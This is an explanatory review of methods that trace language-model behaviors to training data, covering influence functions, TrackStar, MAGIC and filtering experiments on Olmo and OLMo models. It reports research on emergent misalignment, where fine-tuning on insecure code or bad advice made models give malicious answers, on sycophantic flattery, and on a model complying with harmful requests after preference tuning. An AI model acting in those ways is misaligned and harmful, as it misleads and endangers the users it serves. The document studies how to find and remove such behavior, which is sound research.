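A document's gradient is a sum over its tokens, so its score also splits into one score per token. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, used these token scores to find a weakness in the usual choice of loss. In the toy model, the gradient on the "mat" example is −(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of "mat". It is −0.5 at the start of training but only −0.01 once *p* reaches 0.99. A document that taught the model a fact thoroughly can therefore look unimportant after training.

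Yu and colleagues suggest calculating the gradients with the negative log-odds, −ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), whose gradient in the toy model is −1 whatever the probability. They also suggest counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. A token's score still doesn't measure the effect of deleting that token, because the network's response to each token also depends on the text before it.

Storing the gradients for a very large training set is a problem because each full gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights. *TrackStar* compresses each gradient by random projection, which multiplies it by a random table to produce a much shorter list of numbers while roughly preserving dot products. It also estimates curvature from the gradients and rescales the gradients using the optimizer's running record of their size. The compressed gradients can be kept on disk, so handling a new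 query only requires computing its gradient and searching the stored ones. According to Quirke and colleagues, this makes TrackStar the most practical of their methods for large training sets, though it loses some accuracy.

Another shortcut relies on the symmetry of the influence formula, which gives the same result if the query and the training example are swapped. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) use this symmetry in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. They train one copy of the model to predict its own output better and another to predict it worse, taking ten steps for each, and then measure how much each training text's loss differs between the two copies.

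Scoring a training text then requires only its loss under each copy, which takes less computation than finding its gradient. However, the method assumes that the symmetry still holds approximately in a real network after several steps. It also ranks texts by the absolute difference in loss, so the score doesn't show whether a text made the output more or less likely.

### Following the training run

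The methods above, apart from TracIn, use only the finished model. Another approach estimates how an example's effect passes through the rest of training. In the toy model, subtracting the "mat" example's 0.5 contribution from the final weight of −0.12 gave −0.62, but a model trained without "mat" would have ended at −0.5.

The error arises because the change in *w* also alters the size of the next step. At *w* = 0.5 the curvature of the loss is 0.235, so with a learning rate of 1, the second step multiplies a small existing change in *w* by 1 − 0.235 = 0.765. The missing 0.5 becomes 0.38, and the predicted final weight is −0.12 − 0.38 = −0.50. A full training run has one such multiplier for every later step, with a Hessian in place of the single curvature.

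This is still a straight-line approximation at each step. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that its error depends mainly on the learning rate and the number of training steps remaining. They also found that existing formulas were derived for the simple optimizer used in the toy model. Nearly all modern language models instead use AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each weight's step separately. Rederiving the formula for AdamW brought the estimates closer to the true effects in every setting they tested.

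*SOURCE* reduces the computing resources required by dividing the training run into a few segments and treating the gradients and the Hessian as constant within each. It needs a checkpoint for each segment and an approximate Hessian at each checkpoint.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) assigns every training example an importance of 1 and calculates the exact derivative of the query loss with respect to each importance, through the entire training run. It works backward from the final weights one step at a time, restoring the model and optimizer state at each step and adding up the contribution of each example in the batch. These derivatives form the influence function for that run. Predicting the effect of removing an example is still an approximation, because it extends a straight line from importance 1 down to 0.

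Each MAGIC query takes about three to five times as much compute as training the model. Ilyas and Engstrom found MAGIC much faster than EK-FAC for a single query, but its total compute grows with every query, while EK-FAC's hardly changes. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the compute by measuring weighted combinations of queries, with one backward pass for each combination, and estimating the attributions for individual queries from the results.

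MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the data have small and regular effects on the derivatives. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth in this sense and need adjusting. Both MAGIC and SOURCE need intermediate checkpoints, so outside researchers who have only a company's final weights can use these methods only on their own fine-tuning runs.

### Learning the effects from retrained models

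*Datamodels* are the most direct approach. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and record each model's loss on the query. They then fit a linear formula that predicts the loss from which examples were in the subset, and each example's coefficient is its score. The method assumes that the examples' effects approximately add, but it assumes nothing about gradients or curvature. It requires many training runs, though researchers can reuse the same models for any number of queries.

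The scores also depend on the size of the subsets. If we fit θ to each of the six pairs from 1, 2, 3 and 10, we can predict all six results exactly by adding *x*/2 for each number *x* in the pair. The 10 therefore counts for 5 in a model trained on two numbers, but only 2.5 in the model trained on all four.

*TRAK* is also designed to predict the results of retraining, but it replaces most of the retraining with gradients. It compresses the gradients by random projection, corrects for curvature in the compressed space, and averages the scores over several trained models or checkpoints. It therefore requires computing one gradient per example for each model in the average. It relies on much the same approximations as an influence function, along with the assumption that the projection preserves the relevant differences between gradients.

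### Representing a disposition

The loss on one flattering reply is a poor measure of flattery, because a model could become less likely to produce that exact reply and still flatter just as often in different words. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that using a single example as the query also favors training examples that share its wording or format.

One way around this is to average the gradients of many queries. Quirke and colleagues instead sample several responses to a prompt, have a language model grade how strongly each one shows the behavior, and weight the gradients by grade. The combined gradient then points toward more of the behavior, whatever words the model uses.

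Kowal and colleagues instead use the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes inside its layers as it processes a text. Researchers have found directions in these activations that seem to correspond to traits such as sycophancy. One way to find such a direction is to train a *probe*, a simple classifier that separates activations with the trait from activations without it. *Concept Influence* takes the usual influence formula and replaces the gradient of the query loss with the gradient of the activation along the chosen direction. The score then estimates how much a training example increased the activity associated with the trait. Concept Influence takes about as long to compute as an ordinary influence function. In their test with EK-FAC, both took a little under 20 minutes to score 1,000 training examples.

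Two faster scores don't use gradients. The first, from earlier work on "persona vectors", measures the difference along the trait's direction between the activations for the training response and those for the response the model would have given on its own. This took 142 seconds. The second uses only the training response and took 57 seconds. It can give a high score to a flattering example even if the model already answers that way, in which case training on the example would change little.

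Kowal and colleagues derive both scores from Concept Influence by ignoring curvature and assuming that training on one text moves the activations for other texts in the same simple way. The last step, which replaces a gradient with a difference between activations, is more a rough analogy than a calculation. The methods also need a direction that matches the intended trait. If the probe has learned to detect politeness instead of flattery, polite text will score highest. Retraining experiments are needed to test whether removing the highest-scoring examples reduces a trait.

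### The linear datamodeling score

To compare methods, researchers often use the *linear datamodeling score*. They remove a random subset of the training data, such as 1%, retrain the model, and record the change in a query's loss. They also predict the change by adding up the scores the method gave to the removed examples. They repeat this for many random subsets and calculate the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual changes, which compares only their order. They then average the correlation over queries. A score of 1 means the method ranked the subsets perfectly, and 0 means its ranking was no better than chance.

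A method can get a perfect score even if its predictions are inaccurate. If we apply the same test to the four numbers, removing one at a time, the influence function scores 1, although every change it predicts in the query loss is wrong.

Quirke and colleagues tested four methods on the same task, using GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. MAGIC scored 0.98, SOURCE 0.39, EK-FAC 0.26 and TrackStar 0.18. The highest recent score on a language model is 0.995, which Chen and colleagues got with MAGIC by removing 1% of the data from the fine-tuning of a 92-million-parameter model on short children's stories. MAGIC also scored 0.91 on a small image classifier, but this fell to 0.78 when they removed 5% of the data, because the linear prediction had to extrapolate further. Their version for many queries, which uses less compute, scored 0.39 on the language model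 with 50 backward passes for 500 queries, and 0.55 with 100.

These tests favor MAGIC because the retrained models start from the same weights and see the data in the same order as the original, so the data are the only thing that changes. Ilyas and Engstrom chose this setup because differences that come from the seed can't be predicted from the data. To predict how a newly trained model would behave, they suggest averaging the predictions over several seeds. The language models were also small, and the attribution covered only fine-tuning. These tests don't establish how far the scores carry over to other kinds of test.

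### What the scores leave out

Ilyas and Engstrom describe training as a function that takes the importance of each example and returns the trained weights. The objective, architecture and optimizer are part of that function, so they stay fixed in every comparison, as they do in the other methods. The scores therefore rank training data only against other training data, and can't show whether changing the data would matter more than changing one of these.

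In the first flattery table, a perfect attribution method could find the conversations in data B that account for the extra 60 points, but no one could tell from its scores that switching to objective X would also remove those points.

The calculation behind MAGIC could in principle be extended to any setting that varies smoothly, such as the learning rate. However, a derivative per unit of learning rate and a derivative per training example are in different units, so they can't be compared directly. The calculation also can't be extended to the choice of architecture, because a derivative requires small steps and there are none between one architecture and another.

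In reinforcement learning, removing one early prompt could change the responses that the model writes to later prompts and then learns from. A method that treats the recorded responses as fixed would miss this part of the prompt's effect.

The seed can also determine a behavior without affecting any example's score. The answer at *x* = 3 from the learner with weights *a* and *c* depends on the seed. But removing any one of its three training points and retraining from the same starting weights gives the same answer, so every leave-one-out effect is zero.

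## How accurate are the methods that trace behavior to data?

Attribution methods often find relevant training text, but their scores poorly predict how a model would behave if a developer removed one particular example and retrained. In the most direct test on pretraining data, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026, *Under the Influence*) trained small GPT-2-type language models twice, once on a full corpus and once without the sentences that carried a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They then selected the test items that only the first model got right. The removed sentences are the likely source of those right answers, so a good attribution method should rank them near the top.

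The team scored about five million sentences with gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC, and counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences for each test item contained the pattern or fact. The table gives the results for the largest models, with the best method in each row.

| Pattern or fact | Accuracy with the sentences | Accuracy without them | Share of top ten with the pattern or fact |
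|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | Up to 51% |
| Limits on how questions can be formed | 58.7% | 44.5% | Up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
| Facts, model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% |
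| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |

Even 26% is far better than chance, because the sentences about any one fact make up a tiny fraction of the five million sentences. But the test was easier than ordinary use. The team ranked sentences by their score for the correct answer minus their score for a wrong one, such as the same sentence with "herself". Someone investigating a model's reply usually has no matching wrong version to subtract. For the "himself" and "anymore" patterns, the score for the correct sentence alone wasn't enough to find the right training text.

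BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, is much simpler than the attribution methods but sometimes did as well or better. It ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It found the "himself" sentences with 100% precision, because the words common to both versions cancel and leave a search for "himself". It matched the best attribution method on questions and did worse on the rest. It did substantially better on facts without the subtraction, which reduces a comparison of "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany" to a search for "France".

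A retrieved sentence that lacks the pattern may still be a real influence. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top-ten sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two entities, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Some of these single mentions may have contributed to the answer, but Sindlinger and colleagues didn't retrain the model without them, so the experiment can't separate indirect influences from errors. About 22% of the top sentences were fragments with no finite verb, such as a place and a date, and these do look like an artifact. The team attributes them to a step that rescales every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

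Removing a fact's sentences lowered accuracy by only 3 to 4 percentage points, because gains on some facts partly offset losses on others. The Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts that its corpus supported. The retrained model got 261 of those learned facts wrong, but it got roughly 160 others right that the first model had missed. To explain the gains, the team suggests that removing text about Warsaw, for example, made the model less likely to answer "Warsaw" to questions about other capitals. Some of the change may also be due to chance, because the two models saw their data in different orders and the team trained only one of each.

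About 60% of the learned facts remained after the removal. The filter could have missed sentences that used an unusual name, and it kept many that mentioned only one of the entities. A model can also guess an answer from related facts, so even a perfect list of the sentences that state a fact may leave out data the model needs to produce it.

### What the formula predicts when training stops early

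Training usually stops before a neural network reaches the minimum that the influence formula assumes. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) splits the difference between the formula's estimates and the results of retraining into five parts.

The *warm-start gap* arises because the formula describes a small move from the finished weights, while retraining starts from the initial weights. If the loss has many minima, the two can end at different weights. The *proximity gap* comes from damping, which holds the weights close to where they were. The *non-convergence gap* comes from stopping training before it reaches a minimum, so part of the change after retraining is the effect of training for longer. The remaining two are ordinary approximation errors. The *linearization error* comes from using a linear approximation, and the *solver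 error* comes from only approximating the product with the inverse Hessian.

The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 illustrate the non-convergence gap. Suppose training stopped at θ = 5, before it reached the minimum at 4. Retraining to the end without the 10 gives θ = 2, a change of −3. But a third of this change would have happened even with the 10 included, because more training on all four numbers would have moved θ from 5 to 4.

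Bae and colleagues define a different target, the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF), that leaves out the effect of further training. For common losses, it amounts to replacing the training targets with the model's own predictions, so that the finished model is already at a minimum, and then pushing up the loss on the example in question. In the example all four targets become 5. Without damping, the new objective is

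½(θ − 5)² − ¼ × ½(θ − 10)²,

which is lowest at θ = 3.33. The PBRF is therefore a change of −1.67. This differs from the −3 that retraining gives, and also from the −2 that removing the 10 causes when both models train to the end.

The team tested five image networks on handwritten digits, removing 20 random training examples from each, one at a time. The formula's predictions had a rank correlation of −0.08 to 0.12 with the results of retraining from scratch, and of 0.52 to 0.99 with the PBRF. In a small transformer language model, the non-convergence gap was the largest source of disagreement. In nearly all the networks, the two approximation errors were much smaller than the three gaps.

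With only 20 removals per network, a correlation must exceed about 0.45 to be clearly different from zero. Still, the contrast between the two targets is too large to be due to chance. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity than people assumed. These estimates are good enough for some uses, such as finding mislabeled examples. They are less helpful to a developer who wants to know whether retraining without some of the data would make a model flatter less, because they don't estimate the effect of retraining. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, likewise reports that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as a way to drop its unrealistic assumptions.

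### When chance is larger than the effect

Retraining on the same data with a new seed also gives a different model. Suppose a model's flattery rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and removing one example lowers the average rate by 0.01 points. For the difference to be twice its standard error, a developer would have to train about 80,000 models with the example and 80,000 without it. If removing 100 such examples lowers the rate by 1 point, 8 models of each kind are enough.

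*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes leave-one-out estimates as "not broken, just noisy". A method could correctly predict the average effect of removing an example and still have almost no correlation with the result of a single retraining. This noise can't fully explain the low correlations for the image networks, since Bae's team retrained from the same starting weights. But one retrained model is still weak evidence about one example, whether or not it agrees with the predicted effect.

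Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose predicting how removing data changes the whole distribution of outcomes across training runs. The average can miss large changes. Suppose that with a certain document in the data, every seed produces a model that flatters 40% of the time. Without it, the rate is 10% for half the seeds and 70% for the other half. The average is still 40%, so the document's *mean influence* is zero, even though removing it makes the result of training much less predictable. The change in variance would reveal this. So would the *Wasserstein distance*, the average distance outcomes have to move to turn one distribution into the other, which is 30 percentage points in this example.

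In a toy regression task, the team found a data point whose removal barely changed the average prediction but greatly increased the variance. With a small network trained on handwritten digits, they correctly predicted which removals would reduce the variance. They haven't shown this for language models.

The same paper gives a new justification for the influence formula, which helps explain why the formula can work without a unique minimum. Under certain conditions on training, the exact derivative through a long run converges to the formula's result plus a component in directions where the loss is flat. On a small dataset about the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two predictions rose to about 90% late in training. But training has to run long enough, and the formula leaves out weights that the loss doesn't constrain at all, like *c* in the earlier two-weight learner.

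### Errors along the training run

Methods that follow the training run avoid some of these problems, and researchers can test them on an easier target with most of the noise removed. Deng and colleagues removed an example from a single training step, replayed the rest of the run unchanged, and compared the actual change in loss with the predicted change. The table shows the rank correlations between the two for their formula, which is corrected for AdamW, and for the older formula.

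| Model and data | Corrected, highest learning rate | Corrected, lowest learning rate | Older, highest learning rate | Older, lowest learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, digits | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, instructions | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

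Learning rate affected accuracy as much as the choice of formula did. The highest rate in the Llama test was 0.000006, a hundredth of the peak rate in Olmo 3's pretraining, and the error also grows with the number of steps after the removal, so the better figures may not hold for a full pretraining run. Deng and colleagues found a way to estimate each example's error without retraining, and the estimate's rank correlation with the true error was between 0.83 and 0.89. An analyst could use it to decide which scores to discard.

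### Do different methods pick the same examples?

Methods that trace behavior to data mostly disagree with each other unless they use the same kind of information. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven language models, each fine-tuned on five datasets. The methods used gradients, the model's internal activations, a separate model's text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), or shared words. Rankings of training examples based on gradients had almost no correlation with rankings based on embeddings.

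The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two training documents another method would rank higher. Random guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods of the same kind. For methods of different kinds, it exceeded 65% only when one used shared words and the other used embeddings.

The pairwise test is also more lenient than it looks. It fits a separate weight for each query, and the weight can be negative, so two methods with exactly opposite rankings would count as perfectly predictable from each other. Those methods would seriously disagree about which documents to delete. This leniency may partly explain why plain gradient similarity and the Hessian-based method did well on the test even though their rankings had a negligible average correlation.

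Even the details of one method can change the ranking. In a small check with 16 queries per grammatical pattern, Sindlinger and colleagues found rank correlations of at least 0.97 between K-FAC and EK-FAC when they applied both the same way. When they compared different ways of saving computation, some correlations fell to between 0.20 and 0.75.

Because these methods disagree, a list of influential documents partly reflects the analyst's choice of method. The disagreement doesn't show which method is wrong, and even methods that agree could both be wrong. If a gradient method and a keyword search find the same documents, a developer has somewhat better reason to investigate them, though retraining is still the main test of whether they influenced the behavior.

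### Patterns across many documents

Some findings concern the kinds of text that score highly and don't depend on any single document. Grosse and colleagues found more abstract influences in larger models, based on shared themes instead of shared phrases, and not only for the reply about being shut down. In the experiments by Sindlinger and colleagues, models trained on more text also had fewer "himself" sentences and more related constructions among the top results for that pattern. Model size and the amount of data both increased in those experiments, so either could be responsible.

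*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2025) applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For math questions, influential documents often showed how to do that kind of calculation, such as in a formula or code, but rarely contained the answer. For factual questions, a document supporting the answer was among the 500 most influential in 30 to 55% of cases. These results suggest that models learn general procedures from many texts instead of recalling solved problems. However, Sindlinger's team showed that high-scoring text can lack a fact even when the model needed the sentences stating it, so the missing answers are only moderate evidence for this conclusion.

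Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, averaged scores over regions of a corpus because they considered scores for single documents too noisy. They sorted the web pages and PDFs in the training data of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model into 576 categories, each combining one of 24 topics with one of 24 formats. They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each category, 5.68 million in all, and used TrackStar to score them against four benchmarks. SocialIQA asks about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations, and the other three test science reasoning, science knowledge and social-science knowledge.

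According to the project page for *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026), the social-reasoning benchmark's scores across the 576 categories correlated only weakly with those of the other three benchmarks (0.06 to 0.22). Those three correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.86, so the scores for social-science knowledge resembled those for science more than those for social reasoning. Social reasoning drew more on literature, customer support and question-and-answer threads, while the others drew more on technical documentation.

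To test the scores, the team used *unlearning*, which trains a finished model to get worse at predicting chosen documents. For each of the 24 topics, they compared unlearning the highest-scoring documents with unlearning random documents from the same topic, using three seeds for each comparison. Unlearning the high-scoring documents lowered social-reasoning accuracy by a median of 1.6 percentage points more than unlearning the random ones. The extra loss was 0.2 points for both science knowledge and social-science knowledge. Of these two, only the science knowledge result was statistically significant, and only on one of the team's tests. For science reasoning, unlearning the random documents lowered accuracy slightly more.

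This comparison supports the social-reasoning scores, but less directly than retraining would. A high score already means that training the finished model on a document should help on the benchmark, so training in the opposite direction should hurt, regardless of what the document contributed during the original training. Both sets of documents also came from the same topic, so the comparison tests the ranking of documents within topics more than the differences between topics on the map. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) cautions against treating the results as a simple recipe, such as adding more literature to improve social reasoning.

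### Claims about one document, a group or a corpus

If a document has a high influence score for a flattering reply, that suggests the finished model's loss on the reply is sensitive to the document. It doesn't show that the model flatters because of the document, or that a new model trained without it would flatter less. MAGIC can support a stronger claim about one particular training run, if the developer can replay it. Otherwise, a high-scoring document is mainly useful to read, since it may be mislabeled or suggest a kind of text to look for.

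Claims about groups of training examples are easier to defend because the effects are large enough to measure. In the fine-tuning tests on GPT-2, MAGIC predicted the effects of removing random groups almost perfectly, while EK-FAC and TrackStar did much worse. But a developer would remove the highest-scoring examples instead of a random group, and those examples may resemble one another, so their effects may not simply add up. Bae and colleagues also found that the linearization error rose sharply as they removed more data. The scores can justify predicting that removing a group will reduce a behavior. To confirm the prediction, the developer has to retrain without that group and without a random group of the same size, using several seeds for each.

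Averages over a whole corpus can justify the claim that one kind of text scores higher than another for a given ability. Averaging over 10,000 documents reduces independent random errors by a factor of about 100, but it doesn't reduce errors that the documents share. The category with the most extreme social-reasoning score, literature in a customer-support format, averages only 245 words per document. Rescaling gradients seemed to exaggerate the scores of short texts in the Wikipedia experiment. If it does the same here, it could explain part of this category's extreme score, but not why the category's scores on the other benchmarks have the opposite sign.

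The averages also measure influence per document, not a category's total contribution. The largest category in Olmo 3's corpus is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest, but the sample included equal numbers of documents from most categories. A small category with a very high average could therefore have contributed less to the model's social reasoning than a huge category with a modest average.

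## Does removing the suspected data remove the behavior?

Removing suspect examples from post-training data has eliminated behaviors when a recognizable minority of the examples caused them. It has mostly left general assistant habits, such as presenting both sides of an issue or reassuring the user, almost unchanged, even when researchers deleted a quarter of the examples and retrained.

### A behavior with a known source

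A filter is easiest to judge when we already know which examples cause the behavior. One such case is *emergent misalignment*, broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow flawed task. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of its answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. When Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the misalignment disappeared.

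In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. Good advice on the same subjects did not produce it, so the bad answers caused the effect, not the subject or the fine-tuning itself. They also mixed good and bad answers while keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad. A filter can therefore prevent the effect here even if it misses many bad examples, as long as it reduces their share enough.

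Rosser and Lee, who in 2026 tested removal on ordinary post-training data, first used emergent misalignment to check their attribution methods. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chats. Four methods then ranked the examples: EK-FAC, a comparison of activation changes, a probe, and a language model that read and graded each example. For each method, Rosser and Lee removed the 6,000 highest-ranked examples and retrained. (The third column of the table follows from their counts.)

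| Selection method | Share of bad examples found | Bad share of the remaining data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 50% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 29% | 12.2% |
| Activation changes | 67.6% | 32% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 24% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 3% | 0% |
| Known source labels | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Random removal left the proportions unchanged but still lowered misalignment by almost 5 percentage points, to 13.9%, so the other methods should be compared with that figure. EK-FAC achieved little further reduction, although it found more of the bad examples than the activation method did. Some bad examples may contribute more to misalignment than others, or the difference may be partly due to chance variation between training runs.

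The test was also fairly easy. The bad examples were all about finance and came from a different source than the chats, so a method could do well by recognizing the topic.

### Seven habits of Olmo 3

Rosser and Lee then turned to behaviors that nobody had planted. They fine-tuned the midtrained 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on about 25,000 examples, or 1% of its SFT dataset. They picked seven behaviors on which the fine-tuned model differed from the midtrained one:

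- using bold text and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- referring to ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning toward politically liberal answers
- leaning toward the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behavior, they wrote 100 test questions and had a language model grade the answers. They removed the 10% of examples that each method ranked highest, retrained from the same midtrained checkpoint, and compared the result with removing 10% at random. They then repeated this with 25%.

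On most behaviors, none of the four methods beat random removal. Refusal was the only clear exception. The result for "your feelings are valid" is especially surprising. Only about 0.2% of the training examples contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", yet removing fifty times that many examples did not make the model use the phrase any less.

Filtering the data with the probe seemed to reduce references to ethical frameworks. But the model retrained on the filtered data also scored like the midtrained model on all the other behaviors, which suggests that the fine-tuning had gone badly rather than that the filter had found the right examples.

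For both-sides framing, the pair also removed more and more of the data in the order given by the language-model judge. The behavior declined, but it declined just as much when they removed examples at random, so the decline depended on how much data they removed and not on which examples the judge chose.

Most of the seven behaviors also came back when Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the midtrained model only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems. Bold text and validating feelings were weaker than after the full fine-tuning, and refusal didn't increase at all. Refusal returned when they supplemented the coding problems with the quarter of the full dataset that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal. Removing the suspected examples had weakened refusal, so both experiments are evidence that these examples contribute to it.

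Bold text is simpler to test because a program can delete the asterisks that mark it in Markdown. Rosser and Lee deleted them from the training data and retrained, but the share of answers with bold text did not fall. This result is less certain than the others. A reader who attempted a quick replication with an AI model's help found that deleting the asterisks did reduce bold text if it covered the right data and not just the coding examples. The reader also couldn't reproduce the original gap between the midtrained model, which used bold in 29% of answers, and the fine-tuned model, which used it in 96%. In the replication, the midtrained model already used bold in 69% of answers, possibly because the test questions were different.

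### Elicited or taught?

Rosser and Lee suspect that most of the seven behaviors were *elicited* (the midtrained model could already produce them, and fine-tuning only brought them out) rather than *taught* (added by the fine-tuning data). In their account, midtraining had already given the model one or more assistant characters, each with many habits, so almost any set of assistant responses, including solutions to coding problems, would bring out the whole character.

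Two experiments support this. In the first, the two researchers began the midtrained model's reasoning with "Okay," a common opening for its reasoning. Together with a check that discarded unusable answers, this moved the model closer to the fine-tuned one and closed the gap entirely for some behaviors. Gaps remained for bold text, validating feelings and refusal, and this opening didn't increase refusal at all. In the second, the researchers cut off responses from the published fine-tuned model just before a behavior appeared and had both models continue them. The midtrained model also showed most of the behaviors. The exceptions were validating feelings and refusal, which the researchers therefore consider taught.

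A rival explanation is that nearly every fine-tuning example teaches the behaviors slightly. A coding answer, for example, could encourage balanced framing through its tone or the order in which it weighs options. Filtering would also fail to remove the behaviors under this explanation, and training on coding problems alone could still produce them, so the main results don't favor either explanation.

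One reader objected that Olmo's midtraining data already resemble its fine-tuning data, which leaves little for fine-tuning to teach. Rosser and Lee had repeated some experiments from the checkpoint before midtraining, which needed four times as much fine-tuning to act as a coherent assistant. Filtering then worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings, and training on a narrow slice of the data brought back less of the behavior. Both results would be expected if midtraining had supplied much of the assistant character. However, models with lower scores for a behavior were often worse assistants in general, so part of the improvement may only reflect general damage to the model.

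The study's scale also limits what it can show. Rosser and Lee used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small adjustment to each layer. At the size they chose, a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs gets about 524,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Their fine-tuned model gave a usable assistant answer only 49% of the time, against 98% for the published model. Full fine-tuning might teach the model more, so there would be more for a filter to remove.

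The measurements were coarse as well. With 100 questions, a drop from 50% to 40% in the share of answers showing a behavior could easily be due to chance. The judge was also instructed to ignore a document's topic and look for indirect signals such as deference, which have little to do with bold text.

### Emergent misalignment may be elicited too

Elicited behaviors are probably not always hard to filter out. Emergent misalignment is not hard to filter out, and there is evidence that it is largely elicited rather than taught. Wang and colleagues further fine-tuned the GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code. About 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. Such quick suppression suggests that the original fine-tuning had mostly changed which of its existing characters the model adopted.

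Nadaf tested this more directly on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Before harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf compared the model's activations on identical response text under prompts that described the speaker as either reckless or careful. This gave a small set of directions that were similar across four unrelated subjects. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad data cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions changed nothing.

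The block also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, so it may have just prevented the fine-tuning from working. But pushing the original model's activations along the same directions, without any fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. So this model, at least, could already produce the broad harmful behavior before it was trained on the bad examples. Filtering out those examples still prevents the behavior, because little else in a normal dataset would bring it out.

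### Where filtering worked on ordinary data

Removing suspected data has also reduced a harmful behavior that nobody planted. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) examines OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. After preference tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model complied with certain harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. The checkpoint from just before preference tuning refused the same requests, and both versions refused them without the instruction.

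The team collected 150 requests on which the two checkpoints differed and averaged the difference in activations between compliance and refusal. They then ranked the 378,000 preference pairs by how closely the difference between the preferred and rejected responses matched that average. In the five highest-ranked pairs, the preferred response complied with an explicit or demeaning request and the rejected one refused it, so these pairs directly rewarded the behavior the team wanted to remove.

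Removing the 30,000 pairs the probe ranked highest, about 8% of the data, and repeating preference tuning cut the rate of harmful responses by 63% without worsening results on tests of math, instruction following and excessive refusal. Removing the same number of pairs chosen by a language-model judge or a gradient method reduced harmful responses less, although both methods did better than the probe at the smallest number of removals tested. Keeping the probe's 30,000 pairs but swapping which response counted as preferred cut the harmful rate by 78%, with a small loss in math.

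Twenty language models had written the responses, and dropping the data from the four most problematic ones cut the harmful rate by 84%. Excluding a model's responses also removes its style and other habits, so this result doesn't show that the harmful pairs alone were responsible. Excluding whole models may still be the most practical option, since a developer usually knows which model wrote each response.

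Kowal and colleagues retrained models to test Concept Influence, their method for attributing a trait to training examples. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained insecure code, bad medical advice, objectionable opinions or mistakes in math. Removing the examples that the method ranked highest substantially lowered a model's score for an "evil" trait in every dataset. Training on only the top 10 to 20% could make the trait stronger than training on everything. For insecure code, the score was about 10%, compared with about 1% for the full mixture.

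A small fraction of a dataset can therefore have an effect that the rest hides. But half of the full mixture was harmless, and some of the increase may come from leaving that half out. To test whether the method had picked out the worst of the flawed examples, the right comparison would be a model trained on all the flawed examples and nothing else.

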